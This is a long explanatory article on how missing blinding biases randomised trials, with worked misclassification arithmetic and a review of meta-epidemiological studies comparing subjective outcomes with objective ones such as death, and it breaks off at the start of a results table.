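# Subjective and Objective Outcomes as the Moderator of Bias in Unblinded Trials

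## Blinding and the difference between subjective and objective outcomes

A randomised clinical trial compares treatments by assigning patients at random to groups, called arms. Blinding means keeping patients, carers, those who score the results and those who analyse them unaware of which arm each patient is in, so that their hopes and expectations cannot affect the result. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), the current guideline on how to report trials, traces blinding to Benjamin Franklin, who exposed mesmerism, a popular 18th-century healing technique, as a sham by blindfolding people so that they could not tell when he was applying it. Many trials are still done without blinding, and a long-standing claim is that this distorts results most when the outcome requires judgement and little when it is objective, such as death.

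Suppose that 200 people with heart failure join a trial of a new drug. Half of them get the drug, and everyone knows who they are. After six months, a doctor with high hopes for the drug rates each patient as improved or not improved. Some cases are borderline, and the doctor leans towards "improved" for patients on the drug. The same doctor also counts the deaths, which requires no judgement. The same trial then makes the drug look better than it is on the ratings but, if the claim is right, gives a sound result on deaths. The CONSORT guideline likewise states that blinding the assessors is "unlikely to matter for objective outcomes, such as death from any cause".

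### Randomisation, and who can be blinded

Random assignment prevents a bias that can arise before treatment starts. If doctors chose who got the new drug, they might pick the healthier patients, and the drug would look good for that reason alone. Randomization balances the arms, on average, on all the traits that affect the outcome, including those nobody has thought of. It also lets statisticians calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed.

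For this to work, whoever enrols the patients must not know which treatment the next one will get. This is called allocation concealment, and readers often confuse it with blinding. Concealment hides the sequence until each patient is assigned and is always possible, while blinding hides the treatment after assignment and is sometimes impossible. For example, in a trial of whether a blood sample hurts less from the ear or from the thumb, patients will know which site was used.

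After assignment, people who know which treatment a patient received can bias a trial in different ways. Patients who know they got the new treatment may report feeling better, and those who know they missed it may drop out or seek other treatment. Carers may treat the two arms differently. Data collectors may repeat an odd-looking measurement in one arm only, or encourage some patients more than others during a performance test. Outcome assessors, who decide whether a patient had the event of interest, may settle doubtful cases in the direction they expect. Analysts can choose the time point that favours the treatment, or find reasons to exclude patients whose results are inconvenient. *Who knew?* (Lang and Stroup, 2020) lists eleven groups that a trial could blind, including pharmacists and the people who write the manuscript.

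The label "double-blind" does not tell a reader who was blinded. Lang and Stroup cite a survey in which 91 physicians gave 17 different combinations of groups that they took the term to cover; 25 textbooks gave nine. When researchers asked trialists whom they had blinded in 200 "double-blind" trials, the trialists reported 18 combinations, and about one trial in five had not blinded patients, carers or data collectors. Lang and Stroup propose dropping the term and including a table in the report of each blinded trial, showing who was blinded, to what, by what method, and whether the blinding held. It matters whether the blinding held because a drug's side effects can reveal who is taking it.

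The ambiguity also weakens research on blinding, because comparing "double-blind" trials with all others cannot show whose knowledge of the treatment made the difference. In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, the MetaBLIND study of 1,153 trials, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) therefore judged separately whether patients, healthcare providers and assessors were blinded. For trials published after 1999, they emailed the trial's authors when the publication left this unclear. They still relied on convention in some cases, counting a placebo-controlled drug trial described as double-blind as having blinded all three groups unless its report explicitly stated otherwise.

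### Detection bias and performance bias

Knowledge of the treatment can bias a trial's result in two ways. Higgins, Altman and Sterne (2017), in *Assessing risk of bias in included studies*, define detection bias as a systematic difference between the arms in how outcomes are determined. It is also called observer bias when the assessor causes it. Performance bias is a systematic difference between the arms in the care patients receive, or in their exposure to anything other than the treatments under test.

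The doctor's generous ratings in the heart failure trial are detection bias, because they make the record wrong without changing the patients' health. If the doctor also sees the patients on the drug more often and catches their complications earlier, that is performance bias. Those patients do better, but because of the extra care rather than the drug. Performance bias can also work against the new treatment. Cochrane, whose handbook sets the methods for many systematic reviews, gives the example of patients who feel unlucky to be in the comparison arm and get the new treatment anyway. This makes the arms more alike, so a real benefit looks smaller.

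Measurement can differ between arms even when nobody knows the assignment. Cochrane's example is a placebo-controlled trial of a drug that causes severe headaches. The headaches lead to more brain scans, which detect more symptomless tumours, even though the drug causes none. Blinding the radiologist would not remove that difference.

The claim about hard endpoints needs to separate bias in assessing outcomes from bias caused by differences in care. An assessor can misjudge almost nothing about a death, so there is little room for detection bias. However, extra care can prevent a real death. Cochrane's handbook notes that knowing the assignment may change how often people visit a clinic without much affecting their risk of dying. That is a reasonable expectation in many trials, but it does not follow from the definition of an objective outcome.

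Both biases can affect patient-reported outcomes such as pain, because the patient both receives the care and assesses the outcome. MetaBLIND addresses this by analysing different kinds of trials separately. One analysis covers trials in which patients report the outcome, where a lack of patient blinding could act through either bias. Another covers trials in which a blinded observer reports it, so any effect of patients knowing their treatment should come through performance bias alone.

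Cochrane has since dropped the terms "performance bias" and "detection bias" from its tool for judging trials, on the grounds that they cause confusion. Cochrane's *RoB 2.0 guidance* (2019) replaces them with "bias due to deviations from intended interventions" and "bias in measurement of the outcome". The new labels are clearer but longer, and Moustgaard and colleagues kept the old ones.

### Odds ratios, ratios of odds ratios and moderators

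To measure how much a lack of blinding distorts a result, researchers need one number for the treatment's effect and another for how that effect changes without blinding. The odds of a bad outcome are the number of patients who had it divided by the number who did not. The odds ratio (OR) is the odds with the treatment divided by the odds without it, so an odds ratio below 1 means the treatment helped. The invented counts below describe two trials of the heart failure drug that differ only in blinding. Each arm has 100 patients, and a patient who died counts as not improved.

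| Outcome | Trial | Bad outcomes with the drug | Bad outcomes without it | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not improved, on the doctor's rating | Blinded | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 | (40/60) ÷ (50/50) = 0.67 |
| Not improved, on the doctor's rating | Unblinded | 35 of 100 | 50 of 100 | (35/65) ÷ (50/50) = 0.54 |
| Death | Blinded | 10 of 100 | 20 of 100 | (10/90) ÷ (20/80) = 0.44 |
| Death | Unblinded | 10 of 100 | 20 of 100 | (10/90) ÷ (20/80) = 0.44 |

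The ratio of odds ratios (ROR) is the odds ratio without blinding divided by the odds ratio with blinding. For the doctor's rating it is 0.54 ÷ 0.67, or about 0.81. A value below 1 means the unblinded trial makes the treatment look better than the blinded one. Here, five generous ratings among 100 patients were enough to lower the ratio to 0.81. For death the ratio is exactly 1.

Many outcomes are numerical scores rather than yes-or-no events. Researchers express the effect on these outcomes as a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between the arms' averages divided by the standard deviation. Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016), in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, put both kinds of outcome on the same scale by multiplying the shift in the standardised mean difference by π/√3, about 1.81, to get the logarithm of the ROR. If unblinded trials favour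 the treatment by an extra tenth of a standard deviation, the ROR is about 0.83.

Real trials that differ in blinding also differ in other ways, so a single ROR is weak evidence of the effect of blinding. A meta-epidemiological study therefore collects many meta-analyses, each pooling trials of one clinical question. It calculates the ROR within each meta-analysis and averages the results.

A moderator is a feature on which the size of an effect depends. In the invented trials, type of outcome is a moderator of the bias from lack of blinding, because the ROR is 0.81 for the rating and 1 for death. This difference does not show why the bias is larger for the rating, since outcomes that need judgement may differ from deaths in other respects too, such as the treatments for which trialists use them.

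### What counts as objective

Testing the claim requires sorting outcomes into subjective and objective ones, and researchers have no agreed way of doing this. Moustgaard, Bello and colleagues (2014), in *Subjective and objective outcomes in randomized clinical trials*, reviewed 90 methodological publications that classify outcomes and found three definitions of "subjective". Some publications use the word for outcomes that depend on the assessor's judgement, some for anything the patient reports, and some for private phenomena, which only the patient can assess. Of the 200 trial reports from 2012 that the team also read, 12 described an outcome as "subjective" or "objective", and none of them defined the term.

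These definitions can classify the same outcome differently. A radiologist's reading of an X-ray is subjective by the test of judgement. It is objective by the other two tests, because the patient does not report it and a colleague can look at the same film. Episodes of vomiting that a patient records at home are patient-reported, though a nurse in the room could have counted them too. Hamilton, Giesinger and Giesinger (2018), quoted in the blog post *We Need to Talk About Objective Measures*, reverse the usual terms and call a well-constructed patient questionnaire an objective tool.

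Knowledge of the treatment can also influence whether an event happens, even when its occurrence is easy to verify. *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* calls an outcome objective when there is hardly any doubt whether it occurred. Readmission to hospital and repeat operations to reopen a blocked artery meet this standard, but a doctor or a patient decides on both, and may decide differently knowing the treatment. Heart attack and stroke also look objective, but there can be doubt about whether one has occurred, because definitions are not fully standardised and records may be patchy.

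MetaBLIND's classification addresses most of this. It sorts outcomes first by who produces them, then sorts those produced by an observer by how much room for judgment the observer has.

| Class of outcome | Example | Where knowledge of the treatment could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Objective: death from any cause | Death | Hardly anywhere in the recording |
| Objective: other | Automated laboratory test that staff cannot repeat | Hardly anywhere in the recording |
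| Subjective: pure observation | Assessment of a radiograph | The observer's interpretation |
| Subjective: interactive | Assessment of clinical status | The observer's interpretation and dealings with the patient |
| Patient-reported | Pain | The patient's own judgement |
| Healthcare provider's decision | Readmission, need for surgery | The decision, even if the record of it is accurate |

The condition that staff cannot repeat the laboratory test matters because they could otherwise rerun it whenever they disliked the result, making the machine's reading less reliable. When a trial merges several events into a composite outcome, Cochrane tells reviewers to weigh each component by how much it contributes. A composite of a few deaths and many heart attacks should therefore be judged roughly as prone to bias as heart attacks alone.

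MetaBLIND also scores observer-reported subjective outcomes from 1 to 3 by how much they depend on the observer's judgement. Two of the researchers scored the outcomes independently, without seeing any trial results. They gave a 1 to heart rate, a saliva dipstick test for cotinine (a trace of nicotine), and the volume of air a person can breathe out in one second. They gave a 2 to superficial infection of a surgical wound, the return of varicose veins, and the failure of a tooth prosthesis. They gave a 3 to the Hamilton depression scale, the Barthel index of how well someone manages daily activities, and change in a global measure of cognition.

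Many readers would call everything in the lowest group objective, so the line between subjective and objective outcomes is partly the researchers' choice. The score also covers only the observer's judgement. The breathing test depends on how hard the patient blows, and unblinded staff can encourage some patients more than others, which changes the reading without anyone misjudging it. MetaBLIND found no average difference between blinded and unblinded trials and no clear trend across the three scores. However, it did not focus on objective outcomes such as death, because its researchers did not suspect any marked effect there.

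AI evaluations also use both subjective and objective outcomes. A person or a model judge (a language model that scores other models' outputs) who rates a system's answers is like the doctor with the rating form. An automatic check, such as a test suite or a test of whether an exploit worked, is closer to the automated laboratory test, although the people running the evaluation can still put more effort into one system than another.

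## How knowledge of the treatment turns into a false effect

An assessor who sorts patients into failures and successes can make two mistakes: passing a patient whose treatment failed, or failing a patient who did well. Two numbers describe how often the assessor gets it right. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of true failures that the assessor records as failures, and specificity (Sp) is the share of true successes that the assessor records as successes. If a share p of the patients in an arm truly failed, then:

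recorded failure rate = Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

The first term is the failures that the assessor caught, and the second is the successes that the assessor wrongly recorded as failures. Suppose 40 of 100 patients truly failed, Se is 0.90 and Sp is 0.95. The assessor catches 36 of the 40 failures and wrongly records 3 of the 60 successes as failures. The recorded rate is therefore 39%, close to the true 40%, even though seven patients have the wrong score. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula and points out that it breaks down when Se equals 1 − Sp. The assessor then records true failures and true successes as failures equally often, so the recorded rate is the same whatever the true rate is.

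### Equal errors shrink a real difference

The formula can also be written as (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1)·p. A blinded assessor should make errors at about the same rate in both arms. The term (1 − Sp) is then the same in each arm and drops out when one rate is subtracted from the other:

recorded difference = (Se + Sp − 1) × true difference

The factor lies between 0 and 1 for any assessor who makes some mistakes but does better than chance, so the treatment looks weaker than it is. *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* (Kahan, Feagan and Jairath, 2017) gives the example of a true difference of 20 percentage points. If the assessor misjudges 5% of failures and 5% of successes, the recorded difference is 18 points, and with 15% of each it is 14. If the drug does nothing, the recorded difference is zero, apart from chance.

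Misclassifying outcomes can affect the ratio of two response rates differently from the difference between them. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Cappelleri and Chambers, 2021) describes an invented trial in which 80% of patients respond to the drug and 40% respond in the control arm. If the assessor misses the same proportion of responders in each arm but never counts a non-responder as a responder, the ratio stays at 2, while the difference and the odds ratio both shrink. False positives distort the ratio more, especially when the event is uncommon. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies* gives an example in which 10% of one group and 5% of the other have the event, so the true ratio is again 2. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 in both groups, the recorded ratio is 1.46, because false positives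 among the many people without the event add a similar number of recorded events to each group.

Misclassified outcomes can greatly shrink the measured effect even in a blinded trial. Cappelleri and Chambers also reanalysed a double-blind trial of sildenafil (Viagra) in which 48% of men on the drug and 14% on placebo reached a normal score on a questionnaire. An earlier validation study had put the questionnaire's sensitivity at 0.97 and its specificity at 0.88. Correcting for the resulting misclassification changed the rates to 43% and 2%, and raised the odds ratio in favour of the drug from 5.8 to 32. The corrected odds ratio is fragile because it rests on an estimated 2.6 responders in the placebo arm, but the formula does predict an increase.

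Missed events alone rarely hide a real effect in a big trial. Godolphin, Bath and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome assessment by central adjudicators in randomised stroke trials*, simulated a trial of 5,000 patients with 1,000 events and a treatment that cut the risk by 18%. They had to delete 649 events, in the same proportion from each arm, before the result lost statistical significance. They did not add false positives, which would have diluted the effect faster.

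### Unequal errors can create a difference from nothing

An assessor who knows the treatment can have one sensitivity and specificity in the treated arm, Se₁ and Sp₁, and another pair in the control arm, Se₀ and Sp₀. This is differential misclassification. If the drug does nothing, p is the same in both arms, and subtracting one recorded rate from the other leaves:

recorded difference = (Se₁ − Se₀)·p + (Sp₀ − Sp₁)(1 − p)

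A doctor who believes in the drug overlooks more failures among treated patients, so Se₁ is below Se₀. The doctor is also quicker to accept a treated patient's success, so Sp₁ is above Sp₀. Both terms are then negative, so the treated arm has fewer recorded failures even if the drug is useless. Suppose half the patients in each arm fail, and the doctor catches every failure in the control arm but only nine in ten in the treated arm. The recorded failure rates are 50% and 45%, a false benefit of five percentage points. The arithmetic is the same when the assessor is a model judge and the arms are two AI systems.

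VanderWeele and Li (2018), in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, prove how unequal the errors in the two groups must be to explain away a whole result. Suppose the assessor records failure in 30% of treated patients and 50% of controls, a risk ratio of 0.6. If the drug does nothing, at least one of two ratios must be 0.6 or lower: the ratio of sensitivities, Se₁/Se₀, or the ratio of false-alarm rates, (1 − Sp₁)/(1 − Sp₀). When the true failure rates are equal, the recorded risk ratio is a weighted average of these two ratios, so it cannot be lower than both.

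That condition is often demanding for a common outcome. It is easier to meet when failures are rare, because the ratio of two small false-alarm rates can be extreme while both rates stay tiny. Suppose a drug is useless and the true failure rate is 2% in each arm. An assessor who catches every failure, but wrongly fails 1% of treated successes and 3% of control successes, will record failure rates of about 3.0% in the treated arm and 4.9% in the control arm. The risk ratio is 0.6, even though the assessor has scored at least 97% of the patients in each arm correctly.

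If researchers know the error rates, they can run the formula backwards to recover the true rate:

p = (recorded rate + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

Edwards and colleagues apply this method separately in each arm when the errors differ between arms. Each arm then needs a validation sample whose true outcomes are known, for instance from a blinded expert's review. Using a single sensitivity for the whole trial would average out the difference between arms that causes the bias.

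Adding assessors may not help either. Kahan and colleagues calculate that if three assessors each independently misclassify 10% of successes as failures, a majority vote cuts the error rate to 2.8%. If all three always make the same mistakes, the rate stays at 10%. Unblinded colleagues who all hope for the same result are likely to misjudge the same borderline patients in the same direction, so their error rate would fall less than if they erred independently and might barely fall at all.

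### The limit set by the share of cases open to judgement

Sensitivity and specificity are limited by the fact that any competent assessor would score some patients correctly. Suppose this is true of most patients in an arm, and only a share g is open to judgement. Let a be the share of the arm's patients who are open to judgement and truly failed, so that a lies between 0 and g. An assessor who passes every open case lowers the recorded failure rate by a, and one who fails every open case raises it by g − a. Neither amount can exceed g, so the recorded rate in an arm is always within g of the true rate.

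The recorded difference between the arms can therefore be wrong by at most the sum of their two shares, or 2g if the shares are equal. The economists Horowitz and Manski proved the general version of this result in 1995. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) restates it for a randomised trial with a yes-or-no outcome, where the usable data limit the true effect to a range as wide as the two arms' shares of unreliable outcomes added together. Only further assumptions about the unreliable cases can narrow the range. If the outcomes of 5% of patients in each arm are open to judgement and the recorded benefit is 20 percentage points, the true benefit is at least 10 points, before allowing for chance.

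*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) contrasts Horowitz and Manski's approach with robust statistics, in which researchers choose, before collecting data, estimators that bad data will not affect much. Horowitz and Manski asked what can still be learned after the data are collected, which is also the question for someone reading the report of a finished unblinded trial.

Death from any cause leaves little room for detection bias because g is close to zero. If it is unclear whether one patient in 1,000 is alive, misjudging those patients can shift the difference between arms by at most 0.2 percentage points, however biased the assessor is.

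The cause of a death can be open to doubt even when the death itself is not. Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery (2022), in *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, reviewed studies that compared local investigators with central committees. The two agreed on the cause of death in 88% of cases in one trial and 92% in another, but they agreed only 54% of the time on how likely the treatment was to have caused a serious adverse event. Disagreement is a rough guide to g, since two people can agree on a doubtful case by luck or differ over a clear one through carelessness. Because g is a share of all patients, not just of those who died, it is about 0.01 for cardiovascular death if 10% of patients die and a tenth of the causes are doubtful.

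### A worked example

In the heart failure trial, 40 of 100 patients on the drug and 50 of 100 without it truly failed to improve, an odds ratio of 0.67. The unblinded doctor records 10 of the 40 treated failures as successes and scores everyone else correctly. That leaves 30 recorded failures against 50, and the odds ratio becomes (30/70) ÷ (50/50) = 0.43. Misjudging 10 of 200 patients, or 5%, therefore produces an ROR of 0.43 ÷ 0.67, or 0.64. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) found the same average ratio in 21 real trials, where reclassifying a median of 3% of patients was enough to remove the bias.

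The effect of 10 wrong scores depends on where they fall:

| Wrong scores | Recorded failures with the drug | Recorded failures without it | Odds ratio | ROR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 50 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 10 treated failures passed | 30 | 50 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| 5 treated failures passed, 5 control successes failed | 35 | 55 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| 5 failures passed in each arm | 35 | 45 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
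| 10 control failures passed | 40 | 40 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

The doctor rates 95% of patients correctly in every row except the first. High agreement between blinded and unblinded assessors therefore cannot show that a trial is free of bias. The doctor's generosity causes little bias if it is about the same in both arms.

The false benefit can also look statistically convincing. With the true counts, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.38 to 1.17, which includes 1, the value for no effect. If the doctor records 10 treated failures as successes, the interval runs from 0.24 to 0.77, which excludes 1. A larger trial would make the false benefit look more convincing, because misjudging the same proportion of 2,000 patients would give the same odds ratio, 0.43, with a narrower interval.

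Godolphin and colleagues simulated the same thing with data from real patients. They began with the blinded committees' verdicts in five stroke trials. For yes-or-no outcomes, they changed randomly chosen treated patients from "event" to "no event" and control patients the other way. They added errors until the new treatment effect differed significantly from the original, and repeated the process 1,000 times. This took errors in 2.1% to 6% of patients. In a trial comparing stents with surgery for narrowed neck arteries, changing about 36 of 1,710 patients was enough. The hazard ratio, which compares event rates over time, fell from 0.94 to 0.54, while agreement with the committee was still 97.9%. Because they stopped at statistical significance, the percentages depend partly on trial size, and fewer errors would already have shifted the estimates.

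Many trials use a blinded committee as a safeguard but, to save money, send it only the events that local investigators suspect. In the worked example, the committee would review the 30 treated patients whom the doctor had failed but never see the 10 whom the doctor had passed, so it would miss the errors. Kahan and colleagues advise against this design even when everyone is blinded, unless investigators refer patients on the slightest suspicion, because the committee cannot identify events in patients it never reviews.

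### Why rare events are more fragile

Suppose the outcome is rarer, with 10 true failures on the drug and 15 without it. The odds ratio is (10/90) ÷ (15/85) = 0.63, close to its value when the outcome was more common. The doctor wrongly scores five of the treated failures as successes. The recorded failures are then 5 and 15, which gives an odds ratio of 0.30 and an ROR of 0.47. The doctor has misjudged half as many patients as before, 2.5% of the total, but has distorted the odds ratio more. The confidence interval moves from 0.27–1.48 to 0.10–0.86, so five wrong scores turn an inconclusive trial into an apparently positive one.

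The reason is visible in a general formula. If an arm of n patients has x true failures and the assessor passes m of them, while scoring the other arm correctly, then:

ROR = (1 − m/x) ÷ (1 + m/(n − x))

When failures are rare, n − x is large, so the denominator is close to 1 and the ROR is roughly the share of failures that the assessor scored correctly. The effect of each wrong score therefore depends on the number of failures rather than the number of patients. For example, five wrong scores are an eighth of the failures if there are 40, and half if there are 10.

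Rare outcomes are more fragile only on the ratio scale. In percentage points, the five wrong scores in the rare case moved the difference between the arms by 5, and the ten in the common case moved it by 10. The fragility also depends on the number of wrong scores not falling in proportion to the number of failures. If an assessor scores a quarter of treated failures as successes, the ROR is 0.64 when there are 40 such failures and 0.73 when there are 10, so the rare outcome is slightly less distorted. False alarms are a more serious threat to rare outcomes because they occur among patients who did well, and there are more of those patients when failure is rare.

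The bias in a ratio therefore depends on how large g is relative to the failure rate. A g of 0.05 is modest when half the patients fail, but if only 5% fail, an assessor could in principle erase every failure in one arm. Even a risk ratio for death can be biased. In a trial where 10 of 1,000 patients die in each arm, omitting one death from the treated arm's record lowers the risk ratio from 1 to 0.9, although the risk difference changes by only 0.1 percentage points.

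### What the theory predicts

An assessor can move a result by at most g, and how far they do move it depends on their leaning. Let k be the net share of open cases that the assessor tips towards success. The recorded failure rate in each arm then falls by g·k. If g is the same in both arms, the false difference is g(k₁ − k₀), where k₁ is the value of k in the treated arm and k₀ its value in the control arm. In the worked example, g might be 0.2, and the doctor might tip half of the open cases in the treated arm and none in the control arm, which gives the 10 points.

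Because detection bias is a product of two parts, it needs both room for judgement and an assessor who favours one arm, whether from an expectation about the treatment or a stake in the result. A subjective outcome should therefore be nearly unbiased if the assessor favours neither arm. MR CLEAN, a stroke trial in which patients knew their treatment, is a possible example. A research nurse who was not explicitly blinded scored patients' disability by telephone, and blinded adjudicators rescored the recordings. According to Godolphin and colleagues, the two scores matched in only 80% of cases, yet the odds ratios were similar, at 0.63 with the nurse's scores and 0.60 with the adjudicators'. There was plenty of room for bias but little sign of it, though *Added Value of a Blinded Outcome Adjudication Committee* cautions that the trial lacked the statistical power to analyse the effects of such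 scoring errors.

Observer bias can also favour the control treatment. Hróbjartsson and colleagues describe a trial that compared oral valganciclovir with an intravenous form of the same substance for an eye infection. The unblinded assessments were far less favourable to the new tablet than the blinded ones. Hróbjartsson and colleagues attribute observer bias to predispositions that may vary unpredictably from trial to trial. If so, an average over many trials will combine strong biases with weak and opposite ones, and may be small even for very subjective outcomes.

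### What the theory leaves out

This arithmetic takes the true failure rates as given and covers only how an assessor might misreport them. Performance bias changes the true rates, and g does not limit it. *Reporting practices and impact of withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment on outcomes*, for example, simulates brain injury trials in which unblinded clinicians' expectations affect whom they keep on life support.

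Missing data can also distort a result, even for an objective outcome such as death. Cochrane gives the example of an arm of 1,000 patients in which researchers know the outcome for 900, of whom 18 died, a death rate of 2%. If 20 of the missing 100 also died, the true rate is 3.8%. Even if every recorded outcome is correct, the true rate could be anything from 1.8% to 11.8%, the same uncertainty as if the outcomes of 100 patients had been open to judgement. Knowledge of the treatment can add to the problem when disappointed patients leave one arm more often than the other.

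Finally, analysts who know which arm is which can pick the most favourable result to report. They can do this even with deaths, which can be counted at 30 days or at a year, alone or as part of a composite outcome. A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit in one analysis, but about a 12% chance in at least one of five independent analyses, even if every patient's record is correct.

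## Comparing blinded trials with unblinded trials

Most trials record each outcome only once, so a single unblinded trial cannot show how much the lack of blinding changed its result. Researchers can instead compare unblinded trials with blinded trials of the same treatment. The first large studies to analyse subjective and objective outcomes separately found that unblinded trials exaggerate benefits for subjective outcomes, with little sign of bias for objective ones. Two later studies, ROBES and MetaBLIND, did not find that difference.

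### The method, step by step

Lumping all trials together would be misleading. A pill is easier to blind than an operation, so a gap between blinded and unblinded trials could simply reflect the treatments they test. Researchers therefore make the comparison inside meta-analyses, where every trial addresses the same clinical question:

1. Collect many meta-analyses and decide whether each trial in them was blinded.
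2. Keep the meta-analyses that contain at least one trial of each kind.
3. Identify the experimental treatment, and code every outcome so that an odds ratio below 1 means benefit.
4. Within each meta-analysis, divide the pooled odds ratio of the unblinded trials by that of the blinded trials.
5. Average the logarithms of these RORs, giving more weight to the precise ones, and convert the average back to a ratio.

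Suppose three equally precise meta-analyses have RORs of 0.81, 0.75 and 1.11. The average is 0.88, which researchers describe as a 12% exaggeration of the odds ratio.

The second step discards a lot of data. The BRANDO study, described below, had 234 meta-analyses, but 77 contained no double-blind trials and 53 contained only double-blind trials, which left 104. The third step matters because the likely direction of bias isn't always clear. If a trial compares two established treatments, an enthusiastic assessor might favour either one, and biases in opposite directions would cancel out in the average. BRANDO dropped 36 meta-analyses for this reason.

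Recent studies replace the last two steps with a single statistical model. For trial *i* in meta-analysis *m*:

log odds ratio = δᵢₘ + βᵢₘ·Xᵢₘ

Here X is 1 for an unblinded trial and 0 for a blinded one, δ is the treatment's effect, and β is the bias in that trial. In the model, β varies between trials of the same question, with standard deviation κ, around that question's average bias. These averages vary between questions, with standard deviation φ, around an overall average b₀. The ROR is the exponential of b₀. Its 95% credible interval is the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the model and the data.

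The two standard deviations are useful because biases in opposite directions can cancel out in the ROR but would still make κ or φ large.

### The early evidence for a difference

*Empirical evidence of bias* (Schulz, Chalmers and colleagues, 1995) examined 250 trials from 33 meta-analyses on pregnancy and childbirth. Trials that were not double-blind exaggerated odds ratios by 17% (ratio of odds ratios 0.83). Poor allocation concealment seemed to matter more, with exaggeration of 41% in trials with inadequate concealment and 30% in trials that left the method unclear. These figures are averages over all outcomes, so they cannot show whether subjective outcomes are more vulnerable to bias.

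Wood, Egger and colleagues (2008), in *Empirical evidence of bias in treatment effect estimates in controlled trials*, combined three earlier collections, with 1,346 trials in 146 meta-analyses. The ratio of odds ratios for lack of blinding was 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.93) for subjective outcomes and 1.01 (0.92 to 1.10) for objective outcomes.

If outcome type is a moderator, the two RORs differ, so the difference itself needs testing. Checking whether one interval excludes 1 and the other does not is an unreliable substitute, because two almost equal RORs can differ in statistical significance, for instance when one group has more trials.

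Wood and colleagues' figures allow a rough test of whether chance explains the difference between the two RORs. Their ratio is 0.75 ÷ 1.01, or 0.74. On the logarithmic scale, dividing the width of each 95% interval by 3.92 gives standard errors of about 0.108 and 0.046. If the two groups of trials are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of 0.108² + 0.046², or 0.117. The 95% interval for the ratio is then 0.59 to 0.93, which excludes 1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

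BRANDO is a larger study of the same kind. Savović, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *Influence of reported study design characteristics on intervention effect estimates*, merged the databases of earlier studies and removed the overlaps, which were extensive: 196 of the 454 meta-analyses shared at least one trial with another. The main analyses used 1,973 trials in 234 meta-analyses. Lack of double blinding, or unclear blinding, went with an ROR of 0.87 (0.79 to 0.96). By type of outcome, the RORs were:

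- 0.78 (0.65 to 0.92) for subjective outcomes, which Page and colleagues give as 0.77 in their review
- 0.92 (0.80 to 1.04) for death from any cause
- 0.93 (0.74 to 1.18) for other objective outcomes, a group that includes decisions such as hospital admission and caesarean section

The pattern resembles Wood and colleagues' result, but the difference is less certain. The ratio of the RORs for subjective outcomes and deaths is 0.85, with an interval of 0.68 to 1.05 from the rough test. Savović and colleagues tested the difference within their model and estimated a 0.94 probability that the bias is greater for subjective outcomes than for deaths, which is reasonable but not conclusive support for the claim. BRANDO is also not an independent replication, because it includes Schulz and colleagues' data and overlaps with Wood and colleagues' collection.

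BRANDO gives firmer evidence that bias is more variable for subjective outcomes. The standard deviation κ was 0.37 for subjective outcomes and 0.06 for deaths, with a 0.99 probability that it is larger for subjective outcomes. If the estimate of 0.37 is right, the RORs of individual unblinded trials would mostly range from about 0.38 to 1.6, even on a clinical question with average bias. A reader could not correct such a trial by removing the average 22% exaggeration, because in some trials the bias would favour the control treatment.

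Smaller studies have had mixed results. *Empirical evidence of study design biases in nutrition randomised controlled trials* reports a pattern like BRANDO's, with no significant exaggeration for deaths and other objective outcomes. Hartling, Hamm and colleagues (2014), in *Quantifying Bias in Randomized Controlled Trials in Child Health*, found no difference between trials at low risk of bias and the rest for either type of outcome. *Trial-level characteristics associate with treatment effect estimates*, a review of literature up to August 2020, reports that 5 of 15 studies of yes-or-no outcomes linked poor or unclear double blinding to significantly larger effects. Among studies that looked at subjective outcomes, 4 of 5 did. These counts have the same weakness as comparing significance between groups, and they may include trials more than once if the studies share them.

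### ROBES and the result for deaths

*Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* (Savović, Turner and colleagues, 2017) repeated the comparison on a new collection of 2,443 trials in 228 meta-analyses. This study, called ROBES, used Cochrane reviewers' existing ratings of each trial's risk of bias related to blinding, which were low, high or unclear. It compared trials at low risk with all others, and 144 meta-analyses contained both.

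The overall ROR was 0.87 (0.80 to 0.93), the same as in BRANDO. It was 0.83 for both subjective outcomes (0.73 to 0.93) and deaths (0.72 to 0.97), and 0.94 (0.81 to 1.10) for other objective outcomes. The ratio of the RORs for subjective outcomes and deaths is therefore 1.00, with a rough interval of 0.83 to 1.21, which includes BRANDO's 0.85 but not Wood and colleagues' 0.74.

ROBES did confirm that bias varies more for subjective outcomes than for deaths (κ was 0.22 against 0.06, and φ was 0.19 against 0.06). Savović and colleagues conclude that a lack of blinding makes results for subjective outcomes less predictable, but they found little evidence that the average bias depends on the type of outcome.

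The finding for deaths is hard to reconcile with the simple version of the claim. Detection bias is a poor explanation for it, so the remaining explanations are performance bias or some other difference between the trials with good and poor ratings.

### MetaBLIND's five comparisons

BRANDO and ROBES combine the blinding of patients, carers and assessors. Moustgaard and colleagues designed MetaBLIND to separate them. They screened 1,042 Cochrane reviews and used Cochrane's ratings to pick out 289 meta-analyses that seemed likely to contain both blinded and unblinded trials. They then read the trial publications and found that 100 of the meta-analyses did not. Excluding these and others left 142 meta-analyses with 1,153 trials. They emailed the investigators of 54 trials, and the 28 replies reduced the share of trials with unclear blinding from 8% to 6%.

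The five main analyses cover only outcomes that trialists measured in the hope of showing a benefit:

| Who was not blinded | Type of outcome | Bias that could act | Meta-analyses (trials) | ROR (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
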